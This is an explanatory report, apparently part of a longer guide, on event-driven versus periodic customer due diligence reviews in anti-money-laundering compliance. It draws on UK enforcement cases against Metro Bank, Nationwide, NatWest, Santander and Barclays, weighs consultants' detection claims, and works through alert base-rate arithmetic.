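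The comparison should also use a fixed baseline, or it will miss the gradual growth described earlier. If Alder Bay's payments grow by 5% a month from its forecast, a rule that flags any month above twice the original forecast will be triggered in the fifteenth month. An analyst will then ask about the growth, and may well conclude that the company is simply doing well and raise its forecast.

Some useful triggers require no forecast. During the pandemic, the UK government paid employers to keep staff on furlough. A furlough payment into a personal account was therefore a strong sign that the customer was running a business through it, which Nationwide's terms prohibited. Nationwide received 33,678 such payments, worth £64.6 million, into 5,191 personal accounts. One customer fraudulently claimed £1.35 million over 13 months and then £26.01 million in eight days.

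That case also shows why a bank has to decide how often to run its rules. Nationwide's software checked payments once a month, so the alert about the last four payments, each of more than £6 million, came at the start of the following month. Analysts then had up to 20 working days to investigate, so they could finish nearly two months after a payment made on the first day of a month. HMRC, the UK tax authority, spotted the fraud before the month ended and had the money frozen, but more than £800,000 had already left the accounts and nobody recovered it.

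Deloitte suggests testing new triggers on a small group first, such as lower-risk customers. This limits the damage if the triggers create more work than staff can handle. But low-risk customers should have few serious changes to find, so such a pilot will mostly measure workload. To learn what the triggers catch, the bank could take changes that past periodic reviews found and check which ones the new triggers would have flagged.

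### Checking that the data arrives

A trigger also has to reach the software that is supposed to act on it. The FCA fined Metro Bank, a UK bank, £16,675,200 in November 2024 because many payments did not reach its transaction monitoring software. Any event-driven review that starts from payments would depend on the same sort of data feed.

The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) explains the error. Metro's monitoring system, which went live on 6 June 2016, took in separate records for customers, accounts and transactions. It accepted an account record only if it already held the customer's record, and a transaction record only if it already held the account's.

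Suppose a customer opened an account on a Monday and made a payment the same day. The export program sent the customer record and the transaction correctly. But it selected account records dated one day before the processing day, and this one was dated one day after, so the program didn't send it. The monitoring system had no record of the account, so it rejected the payment and kept rejecting that account's payments until a later update to the account record caused the program to send it.

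Metro found this in April 2019, while testing an upgrade to another system, and fixed it that July. By then it had affected about 166,000 accounts and more than 46.5 million transactions. The system rejected 1,352,665 transaction records in July and 438 in August, after the fix. Including other rejected data, 60,483,951 transactions worth more than £51 billion went unmonitored between June 2016 and December 2020, about 6% of the total by number.

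Junior staff had noticed that the folders of rejected data were filling up. In January 2018 a senior committee agreed to investigate, then deleted the action from its minutes on the grounds that nobody had yet substantiated the concern. An internal report that April found that only 0.48% of customers were missing from monitoring. It also found that the system had rejected 10.8% of transactions in March 2018, although that figure included internal bookkeeping entries that didn't need monitoring. Anyone who looked only at the customer figure could easily have felt reassured, because customer records were mostly loading properly while account records were going missing.

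The transfer of data between two systems failed. The FCA's view was that Metro should have checked from the start that the data leaving one system arrived in the other. Since December 2020, Metro has done this daily by comparing the number of records sent with the number received plus the number rejected.

That control is sensible, but alone it might not have caught this error. The account records never left the first system, so they may not have appeared in the number sent. The transactions did leave and the second system rejected them, so they would have counted in both systems' totals. The totals could therefore have matched while millions of payments went unmonitored. Comparing the full list of open accounts with the list in the monitoring system looks like a stronger test. Metro did this in July 2019 and found about 238,000 accounts missing. Tracking the number of rejections and investigating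 why it is over a million a month also looks stronger. A dummy account opened and used on the same day would also have shown the fault.

The monitoring system couldn't process old transactions, so after repairing the feed, Metro had to run a separate review of past payments. The review produced 15,108 alerts, 153 SARs and 43 notices closing customers' accounts. That work finished in March 2022, almost six years after the system went live.

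Commerzbank London had a similar gap in its reference lists. In 2015 it discovered that its monitoring tool lacked 40 high-risk countries and 1,110 high-risk clients. Staff had put those clients in the right tier, but the rating was missing from the software that should have applied closer monitoring. Comparing the two client lists would have taken very little time.

### Matching a change to the right customer

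When the data does arrive, the bank has to work out whom it concerns. This requires entity resolution, which means deciding whether two records describe the same person or company. For example, a registry may report a new director at "Alder Bay Furnishings LLC" when the bank's customer is "Alder Bay Furniture". A registration number would settle whether they are the same company, if the bank recorded it. Otherwise the software has to compare the name, address and directors, and may pass doubtful cases to a person.

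If the software links records too readily, it can attach another company's bad news to an innocent customer, and an analyst wastes time investigating. If it is too strict, a real change never reaches the customer's file, and nobody notices because nothing prompts them to look. Banks receive many complaints about the first kind of error and almost none about the second, so they should test for missed matches, for example by entering known changes under misspelled names.

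A bank's own records can also be hard to match. AML RightSource describes customer data scattered across several databases, with no agreement on which version is correct. In Metro's review of past payments, staff first linked the missing accounts to 152,225 customers. A later audit found a coding error and raised the number to 212,205. The extra work produced another 4,946 alerts, about a third of the eventual total.

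### Deciding which changes matter

Most changes are harmless, and a bank that sent each one to an analyst would soon have a new backlog in place of the old one. It needs rules that say what the software can settle. For Alder Bay, they might look like this:

- The registry shows a new office in the same city. The software updates the address and records where and when it got it.
- A director resigns. The software updates the file and recalculates the risk score, and an analyst looks only if the tier changes.
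- Payments exceed twice the forecast. An analyst asks why, and checks whether the trade and ownership on file are still right.
- A new majority owner appears. An analyst identifies Denner and reviews the whole file.
- A known owner appears to match a sanctions list. An analyst checks the match at once, ahead of everything else.

NICE Actimize reports that firms without clear common principles have made inconsistent decisions, especially when they have several lines of business. One department may treat a new director as routine while another opens a full review. Deloitte advises deciding early what counts as a material change. Otherwise, a bank can easily buy the data feeds before it has agreed on the thresholds.

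It seems worth having the software compare each customer with the file as a person last reviewed it, as well as with yesterday's version. A new address, a new director and a new company name over a few months could each pass as minor, but together they look very much like a change of control. It also seems reasonable to let the software raise a customer's risk tier alone but require a person to approve a reduction. A wrong increase leads to an unnecessary review, while a wrong reduction means less monitoring and a later review date, so the mistake may last for years.

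A bank that updates files automatically also needs a record of what the software checked. A file marked "no change" could mean that the registry still listed the same owners last night or that the connection to the registry broke in March. Metro's experience suggests that a bank should store the date of the last successful check for each source and raise an alarm when that date is too old.

### Keeping a maximum review interval

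NICE Actimize says that most firms that adopt perpetual KYC monitor selected data continuously but keep a reduced programme of periodic reviews. It attributes this to gaps in public data, weak controls elsewhere in the firm or caution. This is an impression from consulting work in Europe, not a survey finding, but AML RightSource also calls a process based only on triggers a stated objective rather than a realistic goal, even though it wants to sell banks an alternative to scheduled reviews.

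The case for keeping a maximum review interval is mostly arithmetic, and the earlier example of 1,000 changes of owner gave a rough version of it. To work it out more exactly, assume that:

- a change is equally likely at any moment between two reviews, and each customer has at most one;
- scheduled reviews happen every five years, on time, and find every change that is still unknown;
- triggers catch 60% of changes, each after 30 days;
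- no customer leaves the bank before the next review.

With scheduled reviews alone, the average delay is 2.5 years. With triggers as well, it is

0.6 × (30 ÷ 365) + 0.4 × 2.5 = 0.05 + 1.00 = 1.05 years.

A bank that uses triggers alone has no meaningful average, because it never finds the other 40%. The 60% is an assumption, so it helps to see which numbers matter most.

| Design | Average delay |
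|---|---|
| Five-yearly reviews alone | 2.5 years |
| Triggers catch 60% after 30 days; reviews catch the rest | 1.05 years |
| The same, but triggers take one day | 1.00 years |
| The same, but triggers catch 80% | 0.57 years |
| The same, but reviews every three years | 0.65 years |
| The same, but every review happens a year late | 1.25 years |
| The same, but each review finds only half of the unknown changes | 3.05 years |
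| Triggers alone | 40% never found |

Nearly all of the 1.05-year delay comes from changes that the triggers miss. Making the triggers almost instant saves about 17 days on average, while catching 80% of changes nearly halves the delay. One more source of ownership data would therefore shorten the delay more than a vendor's "real-time" alerts.

The average is the wrong measure for some crimes, though. A 30-day trigger would have come too late for the Nationwide customer who received £26.01 million in eight days. Speed matters a great deal for payments, but coverage matters more for a change of owner that stays hidden for years.

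The row for weak reviews is the most worrying. If each review finds only half of the remaining changes, a missed change waits on average through another full cycle, and the combined system does worse than five-yearly reviews that work properly. This could easily happen where reviewers rely on the customer's word, so the second assumption is the least safe of the four.

If 1,000 such changes happen each year, a bank that relies only on five-yearly reviews will have about 2,500 wrong files at any given time. Adding the triggers reduces this to about 1,050. With triggers alone, the number starts low but grows by 400 a year for as long as those customers stay.

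A bank can estimate its own version of the 60% by having reviewers note, each time a scheduled review uncovers a change, whether a trigger had already flagged it. A bank that stops scheduled reviews loses this check on its triggers. Continuing the reviews for a small random sample of customers would preserve some of the check.

From October 2018, Nationwide's policy set a maximum interval between reviews of two years for high-risk customers, three for standard and five for low. In November 2019 Nationwide lengthened the interval for standard-risk customers to five years, to be supplemented by event-driven reviews. But outside reviewers found in October 2020, and again in June 2021, that it was doing no periodic reviews of existing customers it had not rated high risk. It had postponed its project on event-driven reviews to concentrate on collecting and using customer data. By July 2021 its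 only event-driven reviews were checks when customers opened new accounts, so an existing customer who never opened another could keep an old file indefinitely.

The size of the task may explain some of this. Reviewing about 18 million customers every five years means 3.6 million reviews a year, or nearly 10,000 a day, which Nationwide could have calculated before approving the policy. No plausible number of staff could do that many by hand, so the policy depended on software that Nationwide had not built.

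A firm can check whether its maximum review interval is working by listing, for each tier, the customers whose last completed review is older than the limit, and how overdue the oldest one is. For Nationwide's standard tier, this list would have grown to include most long-standing customers who had opened nothing new. In September 2022, more than a year after the period covered by the fine, Nationwide's own report on its controls still listed the lack of periodic and event-driven reviews as a priority to fix.

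## Acting on a trigger: review, restriction and account closure

Even a good trigger shows only that something may have changed. The bank then has to find out what happened, decide whether it still wants the customer and, if it doesn't, make sure the account closes. The FCA has taken action against three large UK banks, NatWest, Santander UK and Barclays, that received many warnings about a customer and did far too little in response.

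### From alert to decision

Banks divide the work differently but follow broadly the same steps. In the table, the Santander UK deadlines come from the FCA's 2022 notice fining that bank, and the Barclays deadline comes from the FCA's 2025 notice. The law sets the SAR deadlines.

| Step | Choices | Who usually decides | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage | Close the alert, investigate it, or move it up the queue | Alert team | Santander: 30 days to settle a staff report of suspicion |
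| File review and questions | Accept the customer's explanation, ask for proof, or escalate | Due diligence analyst, with the relationship manager | Barclays: 90 days from the trigger, sooner for serious risks |
| New risk rating | Raise, keep or lower it | Due diligence or financial crime team | Part of the same review |
| Limits on the account | None, closer monitoring, a hold on one payment, or a full block | Financial crime team; a court, for a freezing order | Neither notice gives one |
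| SAR | File or don't file | In the UK, the bank's nominated officer | UK: as soon as practicable. US: 30 days, or 60 if the bank can't identify a suspect |
| Keep or close | Keep, keep with conditions, or close | Senior committee, or investigators in simpler cases | Santander: start closing within five working days, then 60 days' notice |

Triage can go wrong before anyone looks at an alert. Santander's software labelled every alert on a small-business account as medium risk, whatever the customer's business or rating, and investigators took high-risk alerts first. In December 2012 the bank had 6,464 medium-risk alerts waiting, the oldest for 161 days. A better queue would account for how far activity exceeds the customer's forecast.

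After triage, the reviewer checks what the bank already knows and then asks the customer about the rest. For Alder Bay in month 20, an analyst would ask what the company now sells, why money leaves its account within days and who owns the business. Each answer needs some proof, such as an invoice or a share register. The bank must also set a deadline for the reply and a consequence for missing it, because otherwise a customer with something to hide can stall the review by answering slowly.

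The bank then has to give the customer a rating that reflects what the review found. Santander failed to do this for a firm the FCA calls Customer B. In November 2015 staff found grounds to suspect the firm of money laundering and saw that it appeared to be moving money for other people, which should have put it in the high tier. But the bank's scoring software rated it medium in February 2016 and again in February 2017.

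While the review continues, the bank can watch the account more closely, hold a suspicious payment or block the account. A block can badly hurt an innocent business, so it makes sense to start with the narrowest limit that deals with the risk. But if the bank sets no limits, money can keep flowing through the account until the review ends, which could take the full 90 days at Barclays.

In the UK, staff report their suspicions to the bank's nominated officer, who decides whether to send a suspicious activity report (SAR) to the National Crime Agency. The bank can report on suspicion alone, without proving a crime. Filing a SAR doesn't settle what the bank should do about the customer. Until February 2016, Santander's investigators had no established way to refer a customer for an event-driven review, so an investigation could end with a SAR and leave the customer's file and risk rating unchanged.

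Closing an account can also take months. Santander decided on 1 October 2015 to close the account of another firm, Customer E, but the account stayed open until 29 January 2016. In between, the account received more than £700,000, even though the bank had blocked it for about three weeks. When a bank decides to close an account because it suspects crime, it should also decide what the customer may do with the account during the notice period.

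### What staff may ask after a SAR

Under the UK's Proceeds of Crime Act 2002, bank staff commit the offence of tipping off if they reveal that someone has made a SAR, or that the authorities are investigating or considering an investigation, and this is likely to prejudice an investigation. The offence carries up to two years in prison. In the US, a bank may not tell anyone involved in a transaction that it has reported the transaction.

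The ban on tipping off doesn't stop a bank from asking ordinary questions. An analyst can ask Ruiz why Alder Bay's payments have grown, because any bank would want to know. Asking about something the bank learned in confidence is harder. If the bank first heard of Denner from the police, a question that named him would probably warn him, so asking who owns the company as part of a routine review would be safer. FATF lets a bank skip its due diligence questions and file a report if it reasonably believes that asking would tip off the customer.

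A UK bank that wants to make a payment it finds suspicious can ask the NCA for consent, and may have to wait seven working days for an answer and another 31 days if the NCA refuses. The customer will ask where the money is, and staff can't give the real reason for the delay.

One precaution is to tell as few people as possible about the SAR, since staff can't reveal what they don't know. But colleagues then make decisions without the most important fact about the customer. In 2015 the Santander team preparing the case for closing one account couldn't open the investigators' records, and nobody told the team that the investigators had already suspected money laundering twice. The law doesn't require that much secrecy inside a bank. In 2016 a law enforcement agency sent Barclays a request about suspected laundering and said that staff could share the contents internally if they removed the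 agency's name.

### NatWest and Fowler Oldfield

Fowler Oldfield, a gold dealer in Bradford, applied for an account at NatWest in 2011. The bank turned it down as too risky, then accepted it after the relationship manager resubmitted the application. NatWest expected sales of about £15 million a year and no cash deposits or withdrawals. Over five years the company deposited about £365 million, of which about £264 million was cash.

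The judge who sentenced the bank, Cockerill (2021), in *Sentencing Remarks of Mrs Justice Cockerill*, gives most of this sequence:

- November 2011: NatWest opens the account and rates the company high risk.
- December 2011 and July 2012: the company appoints new directors. NatWest's policy requires an event-driven review each time, and it does neither.
- November 2012: the annual review falls due. NatWest does not do it, then or in any later year.
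- November 2013: the company starts to deposit cash in significant amounts, £148,760 in the first month. NatWest carries out an event-driven review, but it is inadequate.
- December 2013: a bulk exercise to re-rate customers moves the company from high risk to low, possibly because an earlier project had mislabelled its trade.
- April 2014: the relationship manager raises the rating to medium. Cash deposits reach £1.87 million that month and £2.35 million in June.
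- March 2016: the relationship manager restores the high rating, and NatWest carries out a second inadequate review.
- June 2016: West Yorkshire Police tell the bank about their investigation.

The company deposited up to £1.8 million in cash a day. According to the FCA's *Agreed Statement of Facts*, which sets out what NatWest admitted, the bank's cash centre workers, branch staff and assistant relationship manager made 11 internal reports of suspicion. The monitoring software produced 10 alerts, even though it mistook some of the cash for cheques. The prosecution also said, according to The Independent, that the NCA had asked about the customer because it feared a link to the drugs trade, and that this led to neither a SAR nor another review.

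NatWest's response to the warnings stopped at the investigation stage. Investigators relied too heavily on the relationship manager's explanations and didn't consider the earlier reports together. The relationship manager had argued for taking the customer on and stayed in regular contact with it, and so was poorly placed to judge whether it was telling the truth. The FCA had warned banks about this risk in its guidance, but NatWest's policies didn't address it. The twenty-one warnings about this customer should have gone to someone with no stake in the relationship and the power to stop the deposits.

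About 31 months passed between the change in November 2013 and the call from the police. The company deposited about £9.8 million in cash in the first eight of those months, and about £201 million over the whole period. If NatWest had stopped taking the cash by the end of June 2014, it would have kept out about 95% of the £201 million. The £264 million total also includes roughly £63 million deposited after NatWest had agreed to cooperate with the police, so it overstates what the bank's inaction let through.

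NatWest pleaded guilty, and in December 2021 the court fined it £264,772,619.95. The case was the first in which the FCA had brought criminal charges over money laundering failings. Cockerill found that the bank was in no way complicit in the laundering but was "functionally vital" to it.

### Santander UK and Customer A

In May 2013 a company that the FCA calls Customer A opened an account at Santander UK as a translation business that expected to deposit £5,000 a month. It was really a money service business, a firm that moves or exchanges money for its own customers, and Santander's senior managers did not want any more customers of that kind. Documents the bank collected when it opened the account listed the company under financial services, but nobody at the bank asked why.

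| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| November 2013 | Software raises an alert after transactions pass £1.5 million in a month |
| March 2014 | An investigator looks at the alert, suspects crime and decides to recommend closure. About £26 million has passed through. Nothing follows |
| September 2014 | A second alert. The total is now more than £86 million. A month later, an investigator assumes that the closure is already under way |
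| February 2015 | After a staff report, a third investigator decides that the activity looks legitimate, but refers the account for closure because of the type of business |
| 30 April 2015 | A committee decides to close the account, but doesn't sign its minutes until 22 June |
| 30 June 2015 | Staff email the operations company that closes accounts. It does nothing |
| 16 September 2015 | Staff find the account still open. Soon afterwards a law enforcement agency asks the bank to keep it open |
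| December 2016 | The FCA asks about the customer, and the bank blocks the account |
| 16 March 2017 | The account closes. About £269 million has passed through |

The first alert was triggered when monthly transactions reached 300 times the forecast for deposits. An investigator didn't read it for almost four months, but then sensibly recommended closing the account. The recommendation stalled before the people who could close the account acted on it. Investigators sent recommendations by email, and no system tracked whether anyone had carried them out.

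In June 2014 Santander's staff weren't sure who had the authority to close an account. The bank set up a committee to make these decisions in January 2015, but it was slow. Of 20 cases on its agenda, it might consider five and decide to close one. In October 2015 reviewers found that 24 accounts the committee had decided to close since April were still open. A new unit was responsible for making sure closures started within five working days, but it wasn't yet running properly.

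Santander lost 18 months between the first recommendation and September 2015. The FCA criticises the bank for not checking whether the account still needed to stay open for law enforcement, even after new information arrived in June 2016, but doesn't criticise the decision to keep it open. When staff asked in December, the agency had no reason to keep the account open. A request like this needs an expiry date so that the bank has to ask again.

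Law360's *FCA Sends Banks Strong AML Message With Santander Fine* (2023) reports that the account closed almost two years after the bank decided to close it, but for much of that time the bank kept it open at the agency's request. About £243 million passed through the account after the first investigation began. The FCA doesn't say how much of this came before September 2015, so the effect of the first delay is unclear. Law360 also notes that nobody had made a criminal allegation against Customer A.

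The FCA fined Santander £107,793,300 in December 2022 for weaknesses across its small-business banking, which had about 566,000 customers. It used Customer A as an example of them.

### Barclays and Stunt & Co

Some of Fowler Oldfield's money went from NatWest to Barclays. Stunt & Co, a gold company owned by James Stunt, opened an account there in January 2015. The company put its expected annual turnover at £3 million in its application, although a business plan a month later forecast revenue of about £11.1 million. Barclays rated the company low risk. Between July 2015 and August 2016, Stunt & Co's account received £46.8 million from Fowler Oldfield in 561 payments, 361 of them for exactly £100,000.

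| Date | What Barclays could see | What Barclays did |
|---|---|---|
| July to October 2015 | 105 payments from Fowler Oldfield, worth £8.9 million | Its software raised no alert |
| 8 October 2015 | The customer described a joint venture with Fowler Oldfield and much higher revenue | Kept the low rating |
| January 2016 | Press reports had questioned Stunt's wealth | Started a file review |
| August 2016 | A court order for account records, then a law enforcement request naming Stunt & Co as a main recipient of suspect money | Answered the request but didn't tell its investigators about it |
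| September 2016 | Police raided both companies | Opened an investigation |
| January 2017 | The customer still hadn't answered important questions | Signed off the file review |
| March 2017 | Its investigators' report on the account | Took no further action |
| 2017 to 2020 | Nine more court orders, including a freeze in August 2018 | Didn't reconsider the rating in response to any of them |
| March 2021 | The FCA announced charges against NatWest | Began a full investigation |

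In February 2016, Barclays rightly asked for Fowler Oldfield's audited accounts, its anti-money-laundering procedures and proof that the business had passed tax inspections. Stunt & Co sent two directors' driving licences, a change-of-name certificate, unaudited accounts and a tax registration form that listed Fowler Oldfield as a retailer of food, drink or tobacco. Nobody at Barclays queried the form or chased the missing documents. The bank also asked Stunt's accountant for evidence of his client's wealth and received a vague letter more than six months later.

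Barclays first failed to act when the customer didn't answer properly. It failed again in August 2016, when the team that received the law enforcement request didn't pass it on, so the investigators who began work the next month never saw it. They concluded that the payments fitted what Barclays knew about the business, and their report didn't mention that the police raids concerned money laundering.

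Barclays did not start a full investigation until five years and five months after the October 2015 meeting. About £37.9 million of the £46.8 million arrived between that meeting and August 2016, when the payments ended, so the request from law enforcement, the most striking warning in the case, came too late to stop much of the money. The best chance to stop it was in autumn 2015, when the relationship director heard that the business had changed and the bank could have compared the actual payments with the forecast. A quick response in August 2016 would still have been useful, because an analyst had identified 20 Barclays customers who had dealt with Fowler Oldfield, and the bank did not review its exposure to the company until 2021.

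The bank's estimates also varied. In August 2016 its intelligence team thought Stunt & Co had received more than £59 million from Fowler Oldfield. The 2021 review put the figure at £46.8 million, which the FCA uses.

The 90-day deadline for reviews came into force on 1 January 2017. Five days later, the relationship director signed off a file review that had taken a year. The new policy also listed court orders as triggers, yet Barclays later received nine without changing its view of the customer.

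The FCA fined Barclays £39,314,700 in July 2025. The FCA considers the £46.8 million to be the proceeds of crime. A court had acquitted Stunt of money laundering that March, on the basis that he neither knew nor suspected that the money was criminal. According to the FCA, two directors of Fowler Oldfield, Gregory Frankel and Daniel Rawson, received prison sentences of more than 11 years and 10 years respectively.

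### The Singapore penalties

In August 2023 police in Singapore arrested ten foreigners in a money laundering case that came to involve about S$3 billion in assets. In July 2025 the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's financial regulator, announced penalties totalling S$27.45 million against nine financial institutions that had dealt with people involved. Credit Suisse's Singapore branch paid the most, S$5.8 million.

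MAS said the institutions had suitable policies but applied them poorly or inconsistently. Some didn't follow up clear discrepancies in what customers said about their wealth, as at Barclays. Some didn't properly review transactions their own systems had flagged, and some did too little about customers even after reporting suspicions about them to the authorities.

### What the cases can and can't establish

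These cases are good evidence that warnings alone don't protect a bank, and a lack of alerts was probably not the main problem in either. NatWest had 21 internal warnings about a single customer. Santander's first investigator reached the right conclusion, but it made no difference for 18 months.

Authority and deadlines were missing or weak where action stopped, so it is reasonable to think stronger ones would have helped, though the cases don't prove it. Santander had a five-day rule for starting closures and Barclays had a 90-day rule for reviews, and neither was enough. A deadline probably works only if someone outside the team sees a list of missed deadlines and can insist on action. In all three UK cases, it took the police or the FCA to make the bank act.

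The cases also can't show how often banks fail in this way, because regulators don't publish long notices about reviews that went well. A bank that mishandles 50 of the 10,000 serious warnings it receives each year could get almost the same enforcement notice as a bank that mishandles 3,000 of 10,000, if the police trace a large laundering scheme to one customer at each.

The sample also leaves out failures that nobody discovered and those that regulators dealt with privately. It favours cases involving huge sums, because these are worth pursuing. NatWest and Barclays aren't independent examples, since both handled Fowler Oldfield's money and Barclays reopened its case only because of the charges against NatWest. In Singapore, one would need to know how many institutions dealt with the same people and responded properly.

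Hindsight also makes the warnings look clearer than they were. An investigator at Santander saw one alert among thousands, many of them presumably harmless, whereas a reader of the FCA's notice sees only the alerts that mattered. This is a fair defence of a slow first review, but a weaker defence of what happened after an investigator suspected a crime.

Even the figures in the notices are rarely rates. Santander's reviewers found 24 closure decisions that staff hadn't properly carried out, but the FCA doesn't say how many the committee made in those months. Twenty-four failures out of 30 decisions would mean the process had collapsed, while 24 out of 500 would mean it was mostly working. Any bank could calculate its own rate by checking a random sample of last year's triggers to see how many led to a decision, how long each decision took and whether anyone carried it out.

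## What is known about detection

Nobody appears to have published a controlled comparison that tests whether event-driven review finds more crime than periodic review, or finds it sooner. Enforcement cases can't show this because they start from customers the authorities had already caught. Most existing evidence measures something easier to count than crime, such as the number of alerts a bank's software produces.

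### Four kinds of improvement

A claim that event-driven review "improves detection" can mean at least four things. At Alder Bay's bank they would look like this:

- Fresher files: the bank records Denner as majority owner in month 9 instead of month 36.
- Faster alerts: an analyst hears about the jump in payments within days instead of weeks.
- Fewer false alarms: analysts spend less time on furniture importers that are simply doing well.
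- More crime found: the bank identifies criminal customers it would otherwise have missed.

A bank can achieve any of the first three without the fourth. Having Denner's name on file is little use if nobody asks where his money comes from. A bank can reduce false alarms just by raising its thresholds, but it will then probably miss more criminals.

"False alarm" also needs a definition, because it can mean an alert that reflects no real change in the customer or an alert that doesn't concern a criminal. Suppose a bank's triggers produce 20,000 alerts in a year, of which 18,000 reflect a real change and 600 concern a criminal. The false alarm rate is 10% under the first definition and 97% under the second. A reported fall in false alarms therefore means little unless the bank says which definition it used.

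### Claims from consultants and vendors

The most specific figures come from *Reimagining KYC* (2026), a white paper by Capgemini, a consultancy that sells perpetual KYC services. The November 2025 review by NICE Actimize and Avyse Partners examines whether perpetual KYC is working. Don Johnson of EY gave Romeo his opinion of periodic reviews, and a practitioner gave another in a blog post on Finextra, a financial technology site.

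| Claim | Sample | Baseline | Definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capgemini: 20–40% fewer false positives | Reports by unnamed vendors and consultancies | Not given | Not given |
| Capgemini: case backlogs down 50–70% | "Banks", with no number | Depends on each bank's "baseline maturity" | Not given |
| Capgemini: SAR hit rate up 15–30% | A few cases from vendors and consultants | Not given | Not given |
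| NICE Actimize: less risk of missing true sanctions matches | Organisations across Europe, with no number | Screening with outdated customer data | No count of matches |
| Johnson: periodic reviews of institutional clients are "not particularly effective" | Professional opinion | None | Not given |
| Finextra: most regular reviews find no material change | Not given | None | Not given |

None of these sources discloses a method that others could repeat, so they are weak evidence of any effect. The false-positive figure also doesn't seem to be about event-driven review.

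Capgemini attributes the 20–40% to better watchlist data, better matching software and smarter routing of cases. A bank could make all three improvements and still review its customers every three years. A second note in the white paper supports the same range with two examples. Valley Bank, which worked with the software company DataRobot, had 30% fewer false positives, and a McKinsey report gives a 20–30% fall in false reports. Capgemini presents both as evidence about screening and alert models, and neither compares customers reviewed on a fixed schedule with customers reviewed in response to triggers.

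The figure for SAR hit rates, the share of alerts that lead to a SAR, comes from similar sources: a 25% rise at one US regional bank, a much larger improvement reported by McKinsey, and a 27% hit rate in one alert queue at another institution. The 27% is a rate rather than a change, so it can't show an increase. All three results come from better sorting of alerts.

People also drop the lower ends of these ranges when they repeat them. In the white paper's foreword, Capgemini's head of financial services says that early adopters have cut false positives "by 40%". *Perpetual KYC* (Romeo, 2026) quotes another Capgemini executive, Samar Pratt, as saying that early adopters report a "70% reduction in investigative backlogs". Capgemini's web page for the white paper keeps the full ranges but leaves out the notes, so a reader there can't tell that the evidence concerns something else. According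 to the white paper itself, end-to-end adoption "remains limited", so it is doubtful that many banks could have supplied results for the complete system.

NICE Actimize is more careful. It gives no percentages, reports failures and delays alongside successes, and says that poor data has held up many programmes. Its claim of a lower risk of missing sanctions matches is plausible because, as the Denner example showed, screening can't match a name the bank doesn't hold. But the review doesn't report whether any firm found more matches. It also counts a firm that only does continuous sanctions screening as having adopted perpetual KYC to some degree. By that definition nearly every large bank is an adopter, so comparing adopters with non-adopters would reveal very little.

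The complaints about periodic review may well be true, but they don't establish that triggers work better. A low yield could mean that reviewers miss things or that there is seldom anything to find. If one customer in 1,000 is a criminal, even a perfect reviewer will find nothing criminal in 999 of 1,000 files. Crystal Trout of the advisory firm Baker Tilly told Romeo that the regulatory scrutiny of TD Bank shows that static KYC is no longer defensible. She describes deficient monitoring and late detection of suspicious activity, but a bank can have both problems however it schedules its file reviews.

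### Supervisors and academic studies

Supervisors' evidence deserves more weight because they can see inside banks and have less reason to exaggerate, but it mostly concerns procedures. In 2025 the FCA reviewed due diligence at asset managers, crowdfunding firms, wholesale banks, non-bank lenders and firms that sell contracts for difference, a type of financial bet. It used questionnaires, customer files and staff interviews, and published the findings on 8 April 2026, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray. Some firms had not specified how often periodic reviews should happen or what staff should do in an event-driven review. Others had set a schedule but not kept to it.

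The FCA doesn't say how many firms had each fault, and it did not measure how much crime any of them found. Its findings do mean that a fair comparison should assess periodic review as firms actually carry it out, with some reviews late and others missing, and event-driven review with triggers as they work in practice. A vendor that compares its software at its best with a neglected review queue will overstate the software's advantage.

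*From recovery to balance*, a 2022 report by the Dutch central bank (DNB), looks beyond detection to the effects on money laundering. It describes the academic evidence on anti-money-laundering policy as "cautiously positive". Dutch research found that the EU's Fourth Anti-Money Laundering Directive hindered laundering networks, and a study of nearly 100 countries found that regulation reduces the amount of money laundered. Those studies evaluate whole packages of law, which include reporting duties and penalties as well as customer checks, so a country could get the same benefit with either kind of review.

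FATF's evaluations have the same limitation. They can show that a country's banks do their preventive work badly, but they don't separate the effect of review timing from the effect of everything else the banks do. According to DNB's summary of the 2022 evaluation of the Netherlands, FATF praised national cooperation and the use of data, and called for more work on the abuse of legal entities and on risk-based supervision. FATF will evaluate the UK in 2027.

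The best-measured results come from research on payment alerts. *Fighting Money Laundering with Statistics and Machine Learning* (2022), a technical review, calls the research literature "relatively small and fragmented". One of the stronger studies, *Anti-Money Laundering Alert Optimization Using Machine Learning with Graphs* (2021), used real data from a bank. A model scored the alerts that the bank's rules had produced and suppressed those that looked harmless, removing 80% of the false positives while keeping over 90% of the true positives.

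Unlike the consultants' claims, this study's results are measured against a baseline. They are good evidence that banks can reduce false alarms, but they don't show that event-driven review finds more crime. The model only receives alerts that the rules have already raised, so it can't find a criminal whom the rules missed. A "true positive" here is an alert that an investigator judged suspicious, which may or may not have involved a crime. If the model keeps just over 90% of these alerts, it may discard almost one in ten.

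### Why most alerts are false

Even a good trigger will mostly flag innocent customers, because they far outnumber the guilty ones. Suppose a bank has 1,000,000 customers, of whom 1,000 are committing financial crime. Over a year, its triggers catch 60% of those 1,000 and wrongly flag 2% of everyone else.

True alerts: 0.60 × 1,000 = 600
False alerts: 0.02 × 999,000 = 19,980
Share that are true: 600 ÷ 20,580 = 2.9%

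An analyst would therefore open about 34 files for each real case. The rate of one in 1,000 is an assumption, but it lies between the rates at which large Dutch banks dropped private and business customers for risk. According to DNB, the four largest Dutch retail banks ended relationships with 0.02% of private customers and 0.17% of business customers in 2021 because of laundering or terrorist financing risk. A customer whom a bank drops for risk may not be a criminal, however.

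The table changes one or two numbers at a time.

| Trigger | True alerts | False alerts | Share true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 60%, wrongly flags 2% | 600 | 19,980 | 2.9% |
| Catches 60%, wrongly flags 1% | 600 | 9,990 | 5.7% |
| Catches 80%, wrongly flags 2% | 800 | 19,980 | 3.8% |
| First row, with 40% fewer false alarms | 600 | 11,988 | 4.8% |
| First row, with 80% fewer false alarms and 10% of true alerts lost | 540 | 3,996 | 11.9% |

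The fourth row assumes that the top of Capgemini's range is accurate. Analysts save a lot of work, but the bank finds exactly as much crime as before. The last row uses rough figures from the alert study. Its design has by far the highest share of true alerts but finds the fewest criminals, so a bank that judged its triggers by false positives alone would choose the design that misses the most criminals. The design in the third row finds the most crime, but judged by false positives it looks hardly better than the one in the first row.

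Real alert systems seem to have false-positive rates close to the 97.1% in the first row of the table. *Anti-Money Laundering Alert Optimization Using Machine Learning with Graphs* cites rates of 95–98%, and *Fighting Money Laundering with Statistics and Machine Learning* says the rate can exceed 98%. TCS, a technology company that sells KYC services, found rates as high as 95% in sanctions screening at a major US bank. These systems flag payments or names, so the figures show only that the table's arithmetic is realistic, not how a trigger for file reviews would perform.

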